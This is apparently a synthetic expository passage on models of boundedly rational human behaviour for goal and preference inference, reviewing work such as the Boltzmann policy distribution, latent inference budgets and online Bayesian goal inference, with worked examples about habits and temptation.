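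Collecting more ordinary behaviour is a slow way to learn about a rarely expressed belief. If only one choice in a hundred is relevant, it would take about 5,000 choices to get 50 informative observations of a person. An experimenter can get them faster by creating situations in which the belief matters, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did when they moved an object out of an agent's sight. This is another example of targeted exploration, and it has drawbacks when used with people, since a robot that cuts in front of drivers to learn how they react is experimenting on them.

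Asking can be even quicker. To find out from behaviour whether the walker knows that the bakery closes early on Wednesdays, an observer may have to wait for a Wednesday afternoon when the walker wants bread. One question could settle it today, if the walker answers sincerely. Questions about wants are harder to answer, because the person who keeps taking the snack may not know how much of the choice is due to preference rather than temptation.

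## Models that build in some structure but not full rationality

An observer that sees only a few minutes of someone's behaviour and can't ask questions has to rely mostly on assumptions, but it doesn't have to assume that the person plans well. Several models fix one part of how the person plans, such as the consistency of their planning or their search procedure, and infer the rest from behaviour. Each model can represent some kinds of irrationality but not others.

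### Treating a repeated mistake as a habit

Lowering β cannot capture a regular habit, such as a walker always stepping north first, because under Boltzmann rationality each action is a separate draw. Once the observer knows the goal and β, the walker's earlier actions don't change the prediction for the next step.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, apply the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single actions:

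P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π, with later rewards counting for less. In the model, a person picks one policy and keeps to it, so each action is evidence about which policy they picked.

For example, someone can walk to work by a short route or a long one, and the short one is better by 2.5. For simplicity, the person has only two possible policies, one that takes the short route 90% of the time and one that takes the long route 90% of the time. The first earns 2 more on average, so with β = 1 the observer initially gives the long-route policy a probability of 12%. Each day the person takes the long route multiplies the odds of that policy by 9. Its probability rises to 55% after one day and 99.9% after four, so on the fifth day the observer expects the long route with a probability of 90%. An ordinary Boltzmann observer would still give the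 long route a probability of 8%, the same as on the first day.

The full model allows every possible policy. Before reward is factored in, it weights them by a Dirichlet distribution over the actions in each situation, the same kind of distribution that generated ToMnet's random agents. Laidlaw and Dragan set its parameter α to 0.2, which favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same situation. If two routes are equally good, seeing a person take one of them once raises the predicted probability that they will take it again from 50% to 86%. With α = 1, it would rise only to 67%.

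Nobody can list all these policies, so a neural network f(s, z) represents them. It takes the situation s and a random vector z, and outputs action probabilities. Each value of z is a different policy. Training maximises the average of

β J(π) − d(π)

where d(π) is a score from a second network, which learns to tell the first network's policies from ones drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. This penalty keeps the policies varied. Without it, the network would produce only the best one. In a small grid where an agent carries apples round an obstacle, z had two numbers. One came to control which way the agent went round on the way to the tree, and the other controlled the way back.

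Laidlaw and Dragan drew 50,000 policies from the network, let each play an episode, and trained another network to predict the next action from the earlier ones. This resembles ToMnet's training, except that the population of agents comes from a theory.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked together in three kitchens. They compared it with an imitation network trained on other people's recordings from the same kitchens. The policy distribution used no human recordings in training and adapted to each player within an episode of about three minutes. Its log loss was nearly as low as the imitation network's, while the ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. Laidlaw and Dragan don't report how much data the imitation network was trained on, so it is unclear how much human data their method saves.

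The comparison with random guessing also needs qualifying, because most of the recorded actions were "stay" and a model can score well by predicting that players will stand still. When the researchers left those actions out, the Boltzmann model looked better, though the other two still beat it. The policy distribution then picked the right action slightly less often than the imitation network. A version without any reward information had seemed competitive, but it did poorly on the remaining actions, so knowing what the players wanted improved the predictions.

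Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial teammates, each with a different model of people, and tested them with a simulated human partner. The teammate trained with the policy distribution consistently did better than the one trained with the Boltzmann model. Letting the policy-distribution teammate remember its partner's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising because the method is designed to adapt to individuals. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that teammates with memory are hard to train.

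All these tests assume that the observer knows the reward function. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the model to improve inferences about rewards too, but left that to future work. There is reason to doubt this, because the observer would still infer the wrong preference for someone who prefers meals but always takes the snack. That policy is more probable under a preference for snacks than under a preference for meals. If the person also orders a meal every morning, one of the two behaviours must be a habit that goes against their preference, but the model doesn't identify which.

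The model also gives a very low prior probability to habits that reduce reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a habit that reduces reward by 0.1 a day reduces total discounted reward by 10. With β = 1, a policy with this habit is about 22,000 times less probable than one without it. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that their model may do badly with people whose behaviour is far from optimal.

### Inferring how far ahead a person plans

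A policy distribution can represent a habit without explaining it. The person may have the habit because finding something better would have required thinking further ahead. Boltzmann rationality cannot express this, because an action's probability depends on its value and not on how hard that value is to work out. It gives two routes of equal length the same probability, even if one is a straight corridor and the other winds through a maze.

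Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of planning as something to infer:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | person) π_b(a | s, R)

The sum runs over possible budgets b, such as the number of steps the person looks ahead. π_b is the policy of a planner that stops after b steps of computation, and R is the reward function. The designer fixes the planning procedure, and training fits R and the distribution of budgets. The formula has the same form as Kim and colleagues' mixture, but here the weights are specific to a person or group rather than a situation.

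The planning procedure must be an *anytime algorithm*, one that can stop at any point with a usable answer and builds each step on the last. A single run to the largest budget then also gives the answers for all the smaller ones, so considering 20 budgets takes no longer than considering only the largest.

Jacob and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, five simulated agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps looked for exits in a maze. The second used 46,994 rounds of a game in which a person describes one of three colours so that a partner can pick it out. Here the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning the speaker does about the partner. Suppose a literal-minded listener would pick the right colour half the time on hearing "purple", which fits two of the colours, and 80% of the time on hearing "blue". A speaker who considers this chooses "blue" with probability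 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%, even if "purple" is the more usual name.

The third setting was online chess. The researchers trained a network on about 6 million moves to suggest and evaluate moves, then used another 50,000 moves to fit the budgets of a search that uses the network. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The comparison model in the first two settings is a Boltzmann model. In chess, the comparison model fits how strongly players follow their first impressions rather than the results of their search.

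| Test | Rival model | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|
| Maze: next step | 20 | 44 |
| Colours: intended colour, grouped by players' skill | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Colours: intended colour, grouped by difficulty | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Chess: next move, grouped by player's rating | 43.8 | 44.2 |
| Chess: next move, grouped by time limit | 43.6 | 44.2 |

The budget model's only large gain was in the maze, where the researchers generated the agents from the same model they then fitted. With people, the gain was at most about half a point, and in one comparison the budget model did worse. A chess network that imitated players without any search scored 42.1%, so the search also added little.

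The inferred budgets are more impressive than the predictions. In chess, they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time. In the colour game, the weakest pairs appeared to use only literal descriptions, and stronger pairs mixed in some reasoning about the listener. The fitting procedure used each game's group label, but had no information about which groups were stronger or had more time, so the match between the budgets and these differences is some evidence that the budget measures real planning.

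The human tests involved no uncertainty about goals, since chess players want to win and speakers want their partners to understand them. Only the maze required the observer to infer both what the agents wanted and their budgets. The observer recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to wrong estimates of the rewards. The agents also chose partly at random, which would limit any observer's accuracy. The method therefore has better support as a measure of planning than as a way to learn what someone wants.

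Models that limit how much planning a person can do can explain why someone misses a distant reward or gives up on a hard problem, but they cannot represent mistakes the person would make however long they thought, such as taking the snack despite knowing where the meal is.

### Rationality that varies from place to place

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, keeps the exponential rule but lets β depend on the situation. If c(s) is the cost of passing through situation s, the probability of a path is

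P(path) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) c(s))

The designer fixes a list of features that describe each situation, and both β and c are weighted sums of those features. A low β(s) means the person gives little weight to the costs in that situation.

This can express the snack example. Suppose the snack has a cost of 2 and the meal a cost of 1, so the meal is better. If β is 0.3 at the snack and 1 at the meal, multiplying each cost by its β gives 0.6 and 1, so the person favours the snack. But an observer who sees only behaviour could equally conclude that the snack has a cost of 0.6 and a β of 1. Lerner acknowledges that the cost and the suboptimality can't be told apart using data from one person.

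The proposed solution is to observe several people who share a goal but have different weaknesses. They then have the same cost but different values of β. This fails if everyone has the same weakness, because β is then the same too. The method therefore has the most difficulty identifying biases that most people share, which are the ones psychologists have studied most.

Lerner planned to test the idea on Overcooked recordings from 88 people but did not run those experiments. The only result is that the method recovered the parameters of simulated agents in one small grid.

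### A failed plan that reveals its goal

Critics sometimes argue that inverse planning has to assume rational agents. But Bayes' rule needs only a planner that the observer can run forwards, and it can be a bad one. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, use a planner that often stops thinking too early. It explores possible future states at random, but favours those with a low estimated total cost f, which is the cost so far plus a rough guess of the remaining distance:

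P(explore s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/γ)

Here γ is the amount of randomness in the search. After exploring 38 states on average, the planner stops, carries out a partial plan towards a promising state, and plans again from there. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a plan the agent might be following. It extends the plan in a guess only when the agent reaches the end of it, and discards guesses that no longer match what the agent does. The researchers set the search procedure and its settings by hand, so the method needs no training data.

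In one of their mazes, a red, a yellow and a blue gem are behind locked doors, and each key opens one door and then disappears. The agent picks up a key and walks past the door to the red gem. It ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze and uses its only key on the first of the doors that block the way to the blue gem. It then has no key for the next door and can't reach any gem.

A person watching would probably conclude that the agent wanted the blue gem and didn't think far enough ahead. The observer reaches the same conclusion in stages. It is unsure about all three gems when the agent takes the key, rules out red when the agent passes the red door, and settles on blue when the agent unlocks the first blue door. The planner's estimate of the remaining distance ignores doors, so a planner that wants the blue gem rates the squares beyond that door as promising and may stop searching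 before it finds the problem. Suppose such a planner would unlock the door 20% of the time, and planners that want the other gems would do so 1% of the time. With an even prior over the three gems, this action raises the probability of blue to 91%.

A Boltzmann observer inferred that the agent wanted the red gem, and this inference did not change after the agent wasted the key. For a planner that takes the whole maze into account, using the key on that door is a mistake whichever gem is the goal, because no gem can be reached afterwards. The action therefore does little to distinguish the goals, and later steps provide no information about them.

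Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal in ten episodes, six of them with inefficient or failed plans. These judgements correlated at 0.89 with the new observer's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann observer's. This was only a pilot study, and like the earlier work on food trucks, it measured agreement with onlookers. The researchers also tested whether the new observer could correctly infer real people's goals. Five people played 30 episodes each in two settings. Three-quarters of the way through an episode, the observer's top guess was correct 79% of the time in the mazes, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a task of spelling words with blocks, which had five.

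An older technique, which compares the agent's path so far with the best path to each goal, was more accurate than the method about simulated agents in most tests, but it needed up to 30 times as much computation. It also assumes that the goal is still within reach, so it fails when the agent's own actions have made the goal unreachable.

An agent in this model can be hasty, but it always pursues the goal it has. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two more kinds of error. An agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, such as a bakery with a similar name, or it may plan correctly and then carry out the wrong action. Someone has to write each kind of error into the program. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) concerns a more recent hybrid approach that builds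 agent models from language as they are needed, which could reduce this work.

### An observer with a human memory

Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, put the human limitations in the observer instead of the agent. Their observer has no planner to invert. It stores what it has seen as separate memories, each made up of a situation, an action and an outcome, and bases its predictions on the ones it retrieves. Leaving out a random term, the activation of a memory is

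A = ln Σ (t − t′)^(−d)

where t is the current time, t′ runs over the times when the observer had that experience, and d is the rate of forgetting. The probability of retrieving a memory is proportional to exp(A/τ), so recent and frequent experiences dominate. With d = 0.5 and τ = 0.35, an experience from one step ago is about seven times as likely to come to mind as one from four steps ago. The expected value of an action is the average of the remembered outcomes, weighted by these probabilities.

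The researchers took d and the noise level from earlier work on human memory and did not adjust them. One hundred simulated agents learned by trial and error to find their favourite among four objects. The observer then watched these agents and predicted what each would do in a new grid. To make some grids harder, the researchers placed a less valuable object much closer to the agent than its favourite. The agents often settled for the closer object.

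The observer predicted the object correctly 60% of the time in easy grids and 35% in hard ones, compared with 25% for guessing. In a matching experiment with 198 people, their accuracy did not differ statistically significantly from the observer's in any condition. This does not show that the two are equally accurate, and even equally accurate observers can make different mistakes. The people had also watched 20 episodes, while the observer had watched 500. Nguyen and Gonzalez did not run ToMnet or an inverse planner on the same test, so it is unclear whether memory limits explain human judgements better than those models do.

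The participants also completed questionnaires on false beliefs, perspective-taking and reasoning about what one person thinks another thinks. Their scores did not correlate with how well they predicted the agents. Either the questionnaires were too short to measure these abilities well, or predicting a shape's movements on a grid does not depend much on them.

In a version of ToMnet's swap test, the observer learned from experience that agents return to an object's old place when the swap happened out of their sight. Its predictions were most accurate for agents that used the same memory mechanisms as it did. It was badly wrong about agents that moved at random, because they seldom returned to the old place and the observer treated this as a sign that they had seen the swap and so had a true belief about where the object was.

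The memory model can represent an agent that forgets or gives too much weight to recent events. But it assumes that an agent's favourite object is the one the agent usually ends up with, so it would infer that the person who keeps taking the snack prefers snacks.

### What is gained and what is lost

Ho and Griffiths describe a long-standing tension between making a theory of choice accurate and making it apply to situations nobody has studied. Rational models apply everywhere but are often wrong, while lists of biases are accurate only for the situations in which psychologists found them. Ho and Griffiths suggest achieving both aims with *resource rationality*, the idea that people maximise expected utility after allowing for the limits of their minds and the time and effort that thinking takes. The planners with limited budgets follow this idea, since the same limit can produce different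 mistakes in different situations.

There is fairly good evidence that building in structure reduces the data a model needs, but these models were given other knowledge instead. The policy distribution was given the reward function, and the hasty planner was given the rules of the maze and a short list of goals.

Structured models also have parameters, such as a step budget, whose meaning is defined before anyone looks at the data, unlike the numbers in a character embedding. But, like β, such a parameter keeps its intended meaning only if the rest of the model is right.

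The snack example shows how this can go wrong with a planning budget. The person takes the nearby snack on 80% of evenings, but when ordering in the morning, they choose the meal 73% of the time. Suppose an observer assumes that people choose by the Boltzmann rule but sometimes don't think far enough ahead to consider the meal. The observer can fit both figures exactly by concluding that the person considers the meal on only 27% of evenings. This correctly identifies the person's preference for the meal but gives the wrong reason for their taking the snack. A helper using this model would remind the person about the meal in the evening and expect them to choose it 73% of the time. But the person already knows about the meal, so they will still choose it only 20% of the time.

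If the observer has other evidence that the person plans well, it can't attribute the choices to a short planning budget, so it must explain the evenings and mornings with one preference. With equal numbers of each, the best fit is a preference of 0.14 for the snack, so the observer mistakes the temptation for near-indifference. Shah and colleagues' near-optimal starting point leaves the planner freer to learn such a bias, but the planner is less accurate and needs far more data.

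A black-box model can help researchers find what a structured model leaves out. Ho and Griffiths describe how Agrawal and colleagues trained a neural network on more than 10 million human judgements about which group of pedestrians a self-driving car should hit if it can't avoid a collision. Agrawal and colleagues looked for cases where the network predicted better than a simple, readable model, and added the missing features to the simple model until it did about as well. Peterson and colleagues used a similar comparison to improve theories of gambling.

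This would expose the error in the observer that treats the person as nearly indifferent, because its predictions are poor in both the morning and the evening. The observer with the short planning budget is also wrong, but its predictions match the data perfectly, so to find its error someone would have to remind the person about the meal and see what they do.
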